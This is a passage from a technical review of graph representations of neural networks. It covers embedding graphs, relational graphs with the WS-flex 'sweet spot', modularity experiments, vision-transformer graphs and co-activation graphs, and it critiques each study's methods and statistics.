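Each photograph becomes one node, and each feature $f$ becomes two nodes, $f^+$ for its unusual presence and $f^-$ for its unusual absence. A photograph has an edge to $f^+$ if its value for $f$ is 1, an edge to $f^-$ if the value is −1, and neither edge if it is 0.

The edges between features come from the trained weights and don't depend on the photographs. Let $w_{gf}$ be the weight from feature $f$ to feature $g$ in the next layer, and let $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the weights that $g$ receives from the layer of $f$. The rule is

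$$w_{gf} > \mu_g + k\sigma_g \;\Rightarrow\; \text{edges } f^+\text{–}\,g^+ \text{ and } f^-\text{–}\,g^-,$$

$$w_{gf} < \mu_g - k\sigma_g \;\Rightarrow\; \text{edges } f^+\text{–}\,g^- \text{ and } f^-\text{–}\,g^+.$$

The group set $k = 1.5$. For weights that follow a bell curve, this keeps about 13% of them.

For example, suppose features $f$ and $g$ are in adjacent layers. In one photograph, $f$ has an activation of 5.0. Its mean over the dataset is 2.0 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so its standardised value is 2.5, which becomes 1. Feature $g$ has an activation of 0.75, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standardised value is 2.25, which also becomes 1. The photograph therefore has edges to $f^+$ and $g^+$. Suppose also that the weight from $f$ to $g$ is 0.09, and that the weights into $g$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The cut-off is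 then 0.075. The weight is above it, so the rule adds the edges $f^+$–$g^+$ and $f^-$–$g^-$. The photograph, $f^+$ and $g^+$ form a triangle.

If the weight were −0.09, the rule would join $f^+$ to $g^-$ and $f^-$ to $g^+$ instead. The five nodes would then form a single chain with the photograph in the middle, so there would be no triangle.

Splitting each feature in two neatly avoids the trouble that negative weights cause for Louvain and PageRank. The sign of a weight determines which nodes the rule joins, so the graph needs no negative edges. The rule also partly solves the rescaling problem of ReLU networks. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by ten also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by ten, so the incoming edges stay the same. But dividing its outgoing weights by ten to compensate makes them small relative to the other weights entering the next layer, so the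 unit can lose edges there even though the network computes the same function.

The treatment of filters is cruder. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues add up the grid of weights between two filters. A grid that detects an outline, with positive weights on one side and negative ones on the other, can add up to nearly zero and leave no edge, even if the connection is strong. They also say that an unusually high weight means the two features are positively correlated. A high weight makes this more likely, but $g$ has many other inputs, and the group never checks whether the two activations rise and fall together.

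### Communities of photographs

The experiment used VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and four datasets: indoor scenes (mit67), flowers (flowers102), textures, and knots in spruce wood. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built one graph per dataset, looked for communities in it and checked whether photographs in the same community had the same label. Neither the network's training nor the community algorithm used these labels.

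They used their own algorithm, described in *Fluid Communities* (Parés, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2017) and modelled on fluids that push against each other. The user chooses the number of communities, and each starts at a single random node. The algorithm then visits the nodes in random order. Every member of a community $c$ has a density of $1/|c|$, where $|c|$ is the community's size, and a node joins the community with the greatest total density among itself and its neighbours. For example, a node with three neighbours in a community of 100 and one in a community of 20 joins the smaller one, because 1/20 is more than 3/100. Density falls as a community grows, which keeps any one community from taking over the graph. The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing.

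On artificial graphs with known communities, Parés and colleagues found that Louvain usually did best and that Fluid Communities came close with less computation. For the embedding graph, they made one change, requiring every community to start on a photograph and keep at least one, because a community made only of features has no labels to check.

No two photographs share an edge, so a community of photographs cannot be a densely connected group in the usual sense. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* explains that in a bipartite graph, nodes belong together if they connect to the same neighbours. The same idea applies here, except that photographs can also belong together if they connect to different features joined by strong weights.

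| Dataset | Classes | Photographs (approx.) | Nodes | Edges | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mit67 | 67 | 5,350 | 30,186 | 8,396,939 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| flowers102 | 102 | 8,180 | 33,010 | 9,654,464 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| textures | 47 | 5,630 | 30,459 | 8,561,314 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| wood | 7 | 430 | 25,259 | 5,610,832 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last two columns measure agreement between communities and labels. Both start from *mutual information*, which is how much knowing a photograph's community tells one about its label. If $N$ is the number of photographs, $a_i$ the number in community $i$, $b_j$ the number with label $j$ and $n_{ij}$ the number with both, it is

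$$I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}.$$

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) divides $I$ by an average of the entropies of the two groupings, so that perfect agreement scores 1. The entropy of the communities is $-\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N}\log\frac{a_i}{N}$, and that of the labels has the same form. A well-known flaw of NMI is that it rewards splitting the data into many small groups. The textures dataset has 5,640 photographs in 47 equal classes. Putting every photograph in its own community would score 0.62 with the usual arithmetic average, well above the 0.42 in the table, even though no two photographs of the same texture would be grouped together.

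*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for this. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, give the formula, in which $\mathrm{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information after shuffling the labels at random with all group sizes kept, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathrm{E}[I]}{\bar H - \mathrm{E}[I]}.$$

Random communities have an AMI of about 0, and so do the single-photograph ones. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue that AMI's shuffling is a poor model of the groupings people compare in practice, and they propose another correction. But in their tests of community detection, the two corrections mostly agreed, while ordinary NMI favoured algorithms that found far too many communities.

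So the AMI column is the one to trust, and all four of its values are clearly above chance. With 47 equal classes, an AMI of 0.37 is roughly what would result if a little over half of each community came from a single class and the rest came evenly from all the others. The algorithm therefore picked up real class structure without seeing any labels, though it was far from recovering the classes.

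Only a minority of the edges carry this signal. Edges between features depend only on VGG-16, so all four graphs should contain the same ones, and comparing the graphs' edge totals gives an estimate of how many there are. The flowers graph has about 7,750 more photographs than the wood graph and about 4 million more edges, or about 520 per photograph. At that rate, photographs account for less than a quarter of a million edges in the wood graph, and the other 5.4 million or so run between features. These feature edges make up about 96% of the edges in that graph and more than half in each of the others. Roughly 80% of them probably join the two fully connected layers, because most of the weights are there when each pair of filters counts as one weight.

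A fully connected feature thus has over 1,000 edges to other features, counting both of its nodes. An average feature has about 20 edges to photographs in the wood graph and about 240 in the mit67 graph. The community that a fully connected feature joins must therefore depend largely on the wiring of VGG-16. This may partly explain the low score on wood, but the task is also hard, because even experienced human sorters get only about 75% to 85% of the knots right.

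### The missing comparison

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not test whether the graph reveals the classes any better than an ordinary clustering method would on the original vectors. They agreed that the comparison would be desirable but left it out because "clustering evaluation is a controversial topic", with no single grouping that everyone would accept as correct. For example, photographs of flowers can reasonably be grouped by species, colour or background.

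That is a fair point about clustering in general, but it doesn't explain the omission very well. The group had already scored its communities against the labels and could have done the same for k-means, a standard method that groups vectors around their averages. The paper states that the graph's communities are "significantly different" from those k-means would find, arguing that k-means uses distances and cannot take account of all the paths through a graph. This makes a difference likely, but no experiment measures it, and the graph's communities could be different but worse.

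The edges between photographs and features contain the same information as the three-valued vectors, so only the edges between features add something new. Running the algorithm without those edges, or with their endpoints shuffled, would have shown whether they help. They outnumber the other edges in every graph, so they might also be reducing the photographs' influence on the result. Fluid Communities starts at random nodes, so the spread of scores over several runs would have shown how much they depend on the starting nodes.

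### Triangles through the photographs

Without the photographs, the embedding graph has the shape of the computational graph. Its edges join only features in adjacent layers, so this part is layered and bipartite, and its clustering coefficient is 0. Horta also describes it as directed, but the published edges have no direction, and the Fluid Communities algorithm is for undirected, unweighted graphs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues left directed edges, weighted edges and links to formal descriptions of concepts for future work.

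With the photographs included, the graph is neither layered nor bipartite. A photograph can have edges to features in any layer, and if two of those features are joined, they form a triangle with the photograph, as in the worked example. The nodes still split into three sets with no edges inside any set: the photographs, the features in odd-numbered layers and the features in even-numbered layers.

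Every triangle therefore consists of one photograph and two features in adjacent layers. A strong weight joins the two features, and the photograph shows both in the states one would expect from that weight. To test the group's assumption that strong weights mean correlated features, one could count the triangles for each pair of joined features and compare the counts with those from a graph whose photographs are shuffled.

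Including images also shortens paths. VGG-16 has 15 layers of features, so a path from the first to the last needs at least 14 steps through the weights, but only two through a photograph that activates a feature in both layers. Average path length and betweenness in the full graph would therefore depend as much on the choice of photographs as on the network. The group didn't compute either of these, or any other measure beyond the communities.

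### Later graphs of features and data

The full-network embedding also had uses outside the graph. *A Visual Distance for WordNet* (2018) used the vectors to measure differences in appearance between concepts in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Later graphs with a similar aim often drop the data nodes and keep only the connections between features that those nodes imply. In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021), the nodes are the most active units of one fully connected layer. The weight of an edge is the number of inputs for which both units are more active than their own average for the input's class. An embedding graph could be turned into much the same kind of graph by joining features that share photographs and weighting each edge by the number shared. The resulting graph is smaller and has edges within a layer, but it no longer shows which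 inputs connect two units.

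## The relational graph: units that exchange messages over several rounds

The explanatory graph and the embedding graph both describe networks that have already been trained. Jiaxuan You and colleagues instead started with a graph, built a network whose connections followed it, trained the network and measured its error. They repeated this for thousands of graphs to see whether some shapes lead to better predictions than others. They compared the shapes by clustering coefficient and average path length. A plain layered graph would not allow this comparison, so they used the undirected *relational graph*, which has no layers.

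### One node for the same unit in every layer

Suppose every layer has the same number of units. You et al. merge the first unit of every layer into one node, the second unit of every layer into another, and so on. An undirected edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ means that unit $i$ receives the activation of unit $j$ from the previous layer, and unit $j$ receives that of unit $i$. Every node also has an edge to itself, so each unit receives the activation of its counterpart in the previous layer.

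A layer of computation then becomes one round of message exchange, in which every node sends a message to its neighbours and combines the messages it receives into a new value. If $x_i^{(r)}$ is the value of node $i$ before round $r$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours including itself, the general rule is

$$x_i^{(r+1)} = \mathrm{AGG}^{(r)}\left(\{f_i^{(r)}(x_j^{(r)}) : j \in N(i)\}\right).$$

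The function $f$ turns a neighbour's value into a message, and AGG combines the messages. In a network of fixed width, a message is simply the value times a weight, and AGG adds up the messages and applies the non-linear function $\sigma$:

$$x_i^{(r+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}^{(r)} x_j^{(r)}\right).$$

The edges stay the same from round to round, but each round has its own weights. An ordinary fully connected layer corresponds to a *complete graph*, in which every node has an edge to every other, so the sum covers all the units.

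Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, illustrate the idea with four nodes and every edge except the one between nodes 1 and 3. A fully connected layer of four units has 16 weights. Here, unit 1 doesn't receive anything from unit 3 and unit 3 doesn't receive anything from unit 1, so each layer has 14:

$$x_1^{(r+1)} = \sigma\left(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + w_{14}x_4\right), \qquad x_3^{(r+1)} = \sigma\left(w_{32}x_2 + w_{33}x_3 + w_{34}x_4\right).$$

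Units 2 and 4 still receive all four values. The graph measures ignore edges from nodes to themselves. Node 1 has two neighbours, 2 and 4, which share an edge, so its clustering is 1, as is node 3's. Nodes 2 and 4 each have three neighbours, and two of the three possible edges between those neighbours exist, so their clustering is 2/3. The average clustering over the four nodes is 5/6. Five of the six pairs of nodes are one step apart and one pair is two steps apart, so the average path length is 7/6.

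In a relational graph, the path length between two nodes is the number of rounds it takes for one to influence the other. Unit 1 can affect unit 3 only after two rounds, through unit 2 or unit 4.

Triangles are harder to interpret. The computational graph for two rounds of this example has 12 units in three layers, with 28 arrows between them, and its clustering coefficient is again 0. The triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 4 corresponds to a path from unit 1 to unit 2 in the next layer, then to unit 4 one layer later, and to unit 1 one layer after that. The network is still layered, but its layers can be folded into one undirected graph because You and colleagues gave every layer the same wiring.

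A node can stand for a group of units, so the graph can cover layers of different widths. A message is then the product of a matrix and a vector. Each layer's units are divided among the nodes as evenly as possible. With four nodes, a layer of five units splits into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a layer of nine into 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each node needs at least one unit, so there can't be more nodes than units in the narrowest layer. In a convolutional network, a node is a group of filters and a message is a convolution. Residual networks keep their skip connections unchanged, outside the graph, and ResNet-34 becomes 34 rounds of exchange.

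### WS-flex and the matched budgets

The experiment needed graphs with many combinations of clustering and path length. The classic Watts–Strogatz model of 1998 makes such graphs by arranging the nodes in a ring, joining each to its nearest neighbours and then moving a share $p$ of the edges to random places. Moving a few edges shortens the paths a lot but keeps most of the clustering, a combination known as the small-world property. But in the original model, all nodes start with the same number of edges, which limits the combinations it can produce.

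You et al. relaxed this with a generator called *WS-flex*, which allows the average degree $k$ to be any number. For example, a graph with 64 nodes and $k = 10.5$ has 64 × 10.5/2 = 336 edges. Joining every node to the next five around the ring uses 320 of them. The generator gives the other 16 to randomly chosen nodes, one each, and then rewires as before.

The group generated 2.7 million graphs of 64 nodes, with average degrees from 8 to 62. They sorted the graphs into a fine grid by clustering coefficient and path length and kept one from each occupied cell, which left 3,942.

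At the same width, a network built from a sparse graph has fewer weights than one built from a complete graph, so it needs less computation. To make the comparison fair, You and colleagues widened the layers of the sparse networks until the number of multiplications and additions in each was within 0.5% of the complete graph's. The complete graph had 512 units per hidden layer, and based on the paper's computation figures, the sparsest graphs would have had nearly 800. Any advantage of a sparse graph over the complete one could therefore come partly from the extra units.

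The group turned each of the 3,942 graphs into a five-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolutions. They trained each MLP five times, from different random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, required far more computation, and training one ResNet on it took about a day on eight graphics processors. They therefore used only 52 of the graphs for ImageNet, with three training runs each, in ResNet-34 and a variant of it that needs less computation, in ResNet-50, and in an eight-layer convolutional network. EfficientNet-B0 has a layer with only 16 channels, so they used 48 new graphs with 16 nodes for it.

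### The sweet spot

For the five-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10, You and colleagues report these errors. The three cortex graphs come from maps of connections in animal brains.

| Relational graph | Average path length | Clustering coefficient | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34 ± 0.36 |
| Cat cortex | 1.81 | 0.55 | 33.01 ± 0.22 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1.73 | 0.53 | 32.78 ± 0.21 |
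| Macaque whole cortex | 2.38 | 0.46 | 32.77 ± 0.14 |
| Sweet spot shared by all architectures | 1.82–2.28 | 0.43–0.50 | 32.50 ± 0.33 |
| Best graph | 2.48 | 0.45 | 32.05 ± 0.14 |

The best graph beat the complete graph by 1.29 percentage points (the paper's text gives 1.4). On ImageNet, the best graphs gained 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the architecture. Some of the 1.29-point gain is luck, because the best of 3,942 results is likely to be one that random error helped. The 0.84-point gain for the shared sweet spot is probably a better estimate of how much choosing a good graph helps on CIFAR-10.

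To find the sweet spot, the group divided the graphs into 52 bins by clustering and path length and picked the bin with the lowest average error. They then drew the smallest rectangle around all the bins that were not significantly worse. For the MLPs, this rectangle runs from 0.10 to 0.50 in clustering and from 1.82 to 2.75 in path length. The size of such a rectangle depends partly on the number of training runs, because with few runs it is hard to show that any bin is worse. The paper describes the shared sweet spot as the union of the rectangles for the different architectures, but it is smaller than the MLPs' own rectangle, so it must be the intersection. The best MLP graph lies outside this shared sweet spot.

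In these experiments, error followed a smooth U-shaped curve as the two measures varied, with the lowest errors at intermediate values. The pattern partly carried over between architectures. Across the 52 bins, the errors of the MLPs on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.66 with those of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, which is high for such different networks and tasks. The pattern also took little training to detect. In ResNet-34, the ranking of the 52 graphs after three passes through the training data had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking after a hundred.

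It is less clear that clustering and path length are the reason. Removing edges from a complete graph lowers the clustering and lengthens the paths, so both measures partly reflect how sparse the graph is. In the paper's appendix, a plot of error against average degree alone is also U-shaped. You and colleagues varied each measure while keeping the other within a narrow range, but the number of edges could still change. A more direct test would compare graphs with the same number of edges but different clustering.

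The sweet spot also has exceptions. The graphs ranked much the same in seven-layer MLPs as in five-layer ones, but in three-layer MLPs the correlation reversed. You and colleagues suggest that sparse graphs need several rounds for their nodes to communicate fully, and a three-layer MLP has only one. They found no sweet spot in 11-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10. The eight-layer convolutional network had a sweet spot on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the complete graph outperformed most sparse ones. When they cut the network's width from 64 channels to 16, the sparse graphs again did better. They take this to mean that wiring matters less when a network has more capacity than its task needs.

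The comparison with brains is the weakest part of the study. The two macaque graphs beat the complete graph by almost 0.6 points. The cat graph beat it by 0.33, which is less than the spread of the complete graph's results. All three lie slightly outside the shared sweet spot. Their measures resemble those of the best artificial graphs, but brain graphs are sparse, and nearly any moderately sparse graph does well here. The paper calls these findings preliminary.

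### Wiring is not learning

A relational graph describes only the network's wiring, which the designer chooses before training, so training does not change it. For the dense layers that most networks use, it is the complete graph, with a clustering coefficient of 1 and a path length of 1. Two dense networks with the same number of nodes therefore have the same relational graph, even if one was trained to recognise birds and the other was trained to recognise tumours or not trained at all.

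The relational graph is therefore a tool for designing networks. It is even less useful for explaining what a particular network has learned than the computational graph, whose edges at least have trained weights.

You and colleagues also asked whether a similar structure appears in trained weights without being imposed. They trained a fully connected five-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, divided the units of its hidden layers into 64 nodes and combined the weights between each pair of nodes, across both directions and all the layers, into one number. They then connected only the pairs whose number exceeded a threshold, which gave an unweighted graph. Before training, these graphs looked random, as expected. After training, their clustering and path length had moved towards the sweet spot but did not reach the values of the best graph. They call this result preliminary and suggest that the remaining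 gap might explain why the dense network performs worse.

A problem with this test is that the position of a unit in a dense layer is arbitrary, so the fifth unit of one layer has no special connection to the fifth unit of the next. Renumbering the units of a hidden layer, and moving their weights with them, doesn't change what the network computes, but it does change the extracted graph, because the graph's nodes combine units by number.

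The four-node example can show this if each of two rounds has 14 weights of 1 and the two missing weights are 0. The procedure finds the original graph, with one edge missing and a clustering coefficient of 5/6. Swapping the numbers of units 1 and 2 in the middle layer leaves the outputs unchanged, but the zeros now fall partly between nodes 1 and 3 and partly between nodes 2 and 3. With the same threshold (2, say), both of those edges disappear, the clustering coefficient falls to 7/12 and the path length rises to 4/3.

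In a dense network that starts from random weights, nothing in training favours one numbering of the units over another, so the extracted graph can't show a wiring pattern that runs through several layers. The graph still differs from a random one, probably because training makes some units much stronger than others. Connections among the strongest nodes would then pass the threshold and form triangles. One could test this by repeatedly renumbering every hidden layer at random and extracting the graph again. If the clustering stayed the same, it would reflect uneven strengths and not a learned version of the sweet spot. Methods that find communities in trained weights while keeping the layers separate avoid the problem, because renumbering units doesn't change which of them share a weight.

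### Communities and depth

WS-flex graphs vary in clustering and path length, but they have no built-in communities. Arya and Lee, physicists at Gyeongsang National University in South Korea, added them. Their graphs have 128 nodes in one to eight communities of equal size. Inside each community, the edges are either purely random or follow a *scale-free* pattern, in which a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. A mixing parameter $\mu$ sets the share of a node's edges that lead to other communities. With $c$ communities, the modularity of the graph is about

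$$Q \approx (1-\mu) - \frac{1}{c}.$$

At $\mu = 0$, the communities are separate and modularity is at its highest. At $\mu = 1 - 1/c$, modularity is zero, because edges fall inside communities only as often as they would by chance. Above that value, edges fall inside communities less often than they would by chance.

They turned these graphs into five-layer MLPs and trained them on CIFAR-10, where the complete graph had an error of 33.28%. Scale-free graphs without communities reduced this error by 1.3% on average and 3% at best, and those with communities by 1.3% and 3.3%. Random graphs with communities reduced it by 2.8% on average and 5.3% at best. The paper doesn't say whether these reductions are percentage points or percentages of the complete graph's error. The second seems more likely, and would mean the best graph had an error of about 31.5%, half a percentage point below the best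 WS-flex graph.

Arya and Lee's results point against the claim in their abstract that "coherent, densely interconnected communities" improve learning. For scale-free graphs, adding communities left the average gain unchanged and raised the best gain by only 0.3. Among graphs with communities, error fell steadily as $\mu$ rose from 0 to 1 and the communities dissolved. With two communities, the rank correlation between $\mu$ and error was −0.39 for random graphs and −0.54 for scale-free ones; with eight, it was −0.91 and −0.87. (Arya and Lee interpret the −0.91 as nearly 91% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, or 83%, and here it concerns ranks.) They acknowledge that the best graphs have a modularity near or below zero and conclude that mild separation is enough, but a simpler reading is that separation does not help at all.

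With two communities and $\mu = 1$, every edge joins one community to the other, so the graph is bipartite and has no triangles, which makes its clustering coefficient 0. Good results on this graph are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks need a clustering coefficient of 0.43 to 0.50.

At the other extreme, where $\mu = 0$, the hidden layers split into separate networks that share only the input and output layers. Yet none of the five-layer scale-free networks did worse than the complete graph, so most of the benefit seems to come from sparsity. Arya and Lee suggest that networks with fewer weights overfit less, memorising fewer accidental details of the training pictures. This can't fully explain the earlier study's results, because its matched budgets gave sparse and dense MLPs about the same number of weights.

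With eight layers, the effect reversed. Every scale-free graph with communities that Arya and Lee tested did worse than the complete-graph baseline, and the errors varied more from graph to graph. They suggest the cause is *over-smoothing*, in which repeated message exchange makes all nodes' values nearly alike, but they did not measure it. The theory of over-smoothing comes from graph neural networks, which usually apply the same weights to every edge, so it may not carry over to MLPs in which each edge has its own weights.

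The reversal could also be due to depth alone. Deep MLPs without skip connections are hard to train, so an eight-layer dense network might also have done worse than a five-layer one. The paper gives no separate error for a complete graph with eight layers and uses the same 33.28% baseline for both depths. In addition, one of the two plots of this result uses three communities with $\mu = 0.667$, where modularity is zero, so the graphs in that plot have no actual community structure.

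Arya and Lee say their result reproduces a failure that You and colleagues reported for eight-layer architectures on CIFAR-10, but that failure concerned a convolutional network. Among the MLPs, You and colleagues found the usual pattern at seven layers and did not find it at 11. The two studies are compatible if the advantage of sparse graphs disappears between seven and eight layers. Running the complete graph at both depths would be a better way to check.

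The same paper also tests the 277-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Arya and Lee built networks from the whole system, from its frontal part of 131 neurons and from 131 neurons picked at random, and compared them with a random graph of similar size. The whole system and the random pick both did better than the frontal part. The text gives no error rates and no comparison between the worm's wiring and the random graph, which would be needed to conclude that evolution produced a good design. The random pick's better result is a reason to doubt that the natural organisation of the frontal part helps with sorting photographs. The random pick is probably also sparser, because neurons that are close together tend to share more connections.

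### Other tests of the same idea

*Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (Waqas, Farooq and colleagues, 2022) reused the method with 54 WS-flex graphs to look for networks that withstand noisy or deliberately altered images. Its main measure was *topological entropy*, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. When every node has $k$ neighbours, that eigenvalue is $k$, so the measure mostly tracks how many edges the graph has. Among 64-node graphs, the complete graph has the highest value, $\log 63 \approx 4.1$.

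In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, entropy had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on ordinary images and 0.85 with accuracy under one of the attacks. Denser graphs therefore did better, whereas You and colleagues found that the best sparse graphs beat the complete one in every architecture they tried on ImageNet. Waqas and colleagues don't mention matching the amount of computation across their networks. If they didn't match it, the denser graphs would have had more weights, which could explain the difference. It also isn't clear that entropy predicts robustness specifically, because a network that is more accurate on clean images will often be more accurate on noisy ones too.

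Their results also show that the choice of graph has little effect on accuracy. The 54 ResNets averaged 66.0% on clean ImageNet pictures, with a spread of only 0.62 points. The 54 MLPs averaged 66.3% on CIFAR-10. That is an error of 33.7%, slightly worse than the complete graph's in either of the other studies. Training settings may differ between the studies, but an average WS-flex graph evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement.

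This kind of study may not require an undirected graph. In *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings*, Chatzianastasis, Dasoulas and colleagues (2021) examined 19,020 small architectures as directed acyclic graphs, the type that the relational graph was meant to replace. Each node is a whole layer, and skip connections create triangles, so the graphs' clustering coefficients vary. Performance correlated modestly with average path length (0.32) and clustering (−0.39), each accounting for 10% to 15% of the variance.

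### Relational graphs of vision transformers

A transformer is a network in which units called tokens exchange information through self-attention. In a vision transformer, each token represents a small patch of the picture. Each token can receive information from every other token, so self-attention gives a complete graph, as a dense layer does.

Some researchers have changed that wiring in advance, as You and colleagues did for MLPs. *Core-periphery* graphs have a densely connected core and a periphery with few internal edges. *Core-Periphery Principle Guided Redesign of Self-Attention in Transformers* (2023) uses generated graphs of this kind to control which patches exchange information. *Robust Core-Periphery Constrained Transformer for Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses weighted core-periphery graphs and multiplies the attention scores by the edge values. The printed formula does this before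 the scores are converted to proportions, so a connection with an edge value of zero gets a score of zero but still receives some attention.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers*, instead took the edges from trained weights. This removes the main limitation of the original relational graph, since two trained transformers of the same design can now have different graphs. In the standard vision transformer, the edge values come from the learned position codes of the patches, $P$, and the two weight matrices that attention uses to compare patches, $W_q$ and $W_k$:

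$$\hat A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{P\,W_q W_k^{T} P^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the length of the code for one patch, and the softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The graph shows how strongly patches would attend to each other if only their positions mattered. Chen and colleagues rescale each layer's table to a 14 by 14 grid of patches and multiply the tables together to get one graph for the whole network. They say the main thing missing is the picture's content. This is a large omission because attention in a working transformer depends heavily on what the patches show.

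They measured 21 pretrained models from five families. On two of three datasets, accuracy again had a curved relationship with clustering and path length, and was best at a clustering coefficient of 0.839 to 0.842 and a path length of 1.256 to 1.307. On the third, a small set of flower pictures, the relationship was linear. The models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect both the graph and the accuracy, and 21 models are too few to separate these influences. A small transformer that they trained from scratch gave a more interesting result. After the first 25 rounds of training, its graph measures rose and fell with its accuracy. A graph of the wiring alone could not show this, because the wiring stays fixed during training.

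This sweet spot is far from the earlier one, where clustering was 0.43 to 0.50. The two results come from graphs with different nodes, edges and ways of handling weights, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The thesis *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also notes that researchers represent the same kind of network by very different graphs.

The comparisons with brains have the same problem. Jiaxuan You and colleagues found that their best MLP graphs resembled the cortex of cats and macaques. Chen and colleagues took the measures for MLPs and convolutional networks from that study, but placed those networks close to worms. They placed their own transformers close to rats, cats and macaques, and suggest that this might reflect the superiority of transformers. The two studies match MLPs to different animals, so a resemblance in two summary numbers is poor evidence that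 an artificial network is organised like any particular brain.

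## The co-activation graph: units linked by correlated activity

A dense network has the same relational graph before and after training, so that graph can't show what the network has learned. Vitor Horta and Alessandra Mileo wanted one that could, and in 2019 they adapted the functional graph from neuroscience. In their *co-activation graph*, an edge joins two units, in any layers, whose activations tend to rise and fall together over a set of pictures. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) defined the graph formally in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* and ran Louvain and PageRank on it. These first experiments all used image classifiers, but later work extends the idea to transformers and reinforcement learning.

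The output units are nodes too. They are the only units with names, such as "frog" or "truck", so a hidden unit's edges to them give a first hint of what it responds to.

### From activations to edges

The method runs a sample of pictures through the trained network and records one activation per unit for each picture. For a filter, this activation is the average of its feature map. The method then computes the Spearman correlation between the activations of every pair of units across the pictures.

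Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. Suppose that on five pictures one unit has activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 2.0 and 7.5, and another has 0.3, 0.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The ranks differ by 1 on four pictures and agree on the fifth, so the squared differences $\delta^2$ add up to 4. For $n$ pictures without ties, the correlation is

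$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8.$$

The first unit's activation of 7.5 affects the measure no more than 2.1 would. Horta and colleagues chose this measure because they did not expect activations to be linearly related.

Every pair of units has some correlation, so keeping every correlation would produce a complete graph. The group kept only correlations above 0.3, which removed the weak positive ones and all the negative ones.

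They built three graphs. Two came from small networks they trained themselves, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing and accessories). The third came from MobileNetV2, a much deeper network, which classified 94.43% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its graph has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges. The edges link about 2.3% of the eight million possible pairs of units, an average of 92 edges per unit.

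### Communities of classes

The Louvain algorithm divided the MobileNetV2 graph into three communities. The output units for deer, dog and horse were in one, those for frog, bird and cat in another, and those for airplane, ship, truck and automobile in the third. The modularity was 0.489, and ten runs gave the same result. A random split of the ten classes into groups of three, three and four would put the four vehicles together once in 210 times.

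The group then raised Louvain's resolution setting from 1.0 to 1.2, which in their software favours larger communities. This merged the two animal communities but kept the vehicles separate. On Fashion-MNIST, the default setting gave three communities: tops and coats, trousers and dresses, and shoes and bags. The higher setting merged the first two. The digit communities (0, 2, 4 and 6; 5, 7, 8 and 9; and 1 and 3) are harder to judge, and Horta does not claim any meaning for them.

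The paper gives a modularity of 0.489 for both the three-way and the two-way division of the MobileNetV2 graph. With only two communities, modularity cannot exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.489 would mean that only about 1% of the edge weight runs between the animal and vehicle communities. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the three-way figure was copied by mistake.

In his thesis, Horta used an untrained MobileNetV2 with random weights as a control. Its graph had a modularity of 0.22, and all three of its communities mixed animals with vehicles (one contained airplane, cat, dog and ship). So the split into animals and vehicles comes from training. The drop in modularity is harder to interpret, because denser graphs tend to have lower modularity and the thesis does not give the number of edges in the untrained graph.

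These results concern the ten output units. The communities also contain thousands of hidden units, and the group expected filters for animal parts to be in the animal communities, but left that test for later. The hidden units may also contribute nothing to the grouping of the classes. A trained network that sees a truck probably scores "automobile" higher than "frog", so a ten-by-ten table of correlations between the outputs might produce the same three groups. Neither the paper nor the thesis makes this comparison.

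### Activating a class's units

Horta also tested whether the edges between hidden units and classes match the network's behaviour. For each class, he took the $k$ units most correlated with it from the first fully connected layer after the convolutions, activated them by hand and recorded the prediction. With seven units per class, the Fashion-MNIST network predicted the intended class for all ten classes, and the digits network did so 80% of the time.

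This is better evidence than the communities, because it intervenes in the network. Activating random units would presumably give the intended class about one time in ten. But an easier way to find units that raise the score for "sandal" is to look for large positive weights into "sandal". Horta says he avoided this shortcut by using a layer that does not connect directly to the output. The digits network has three fully connected layers and the Fashion-MNIST network has two. If those counts include the output layer, the chosen layer in the Fashion-MNIST network does feed the output directly, which might explain its perfect result.

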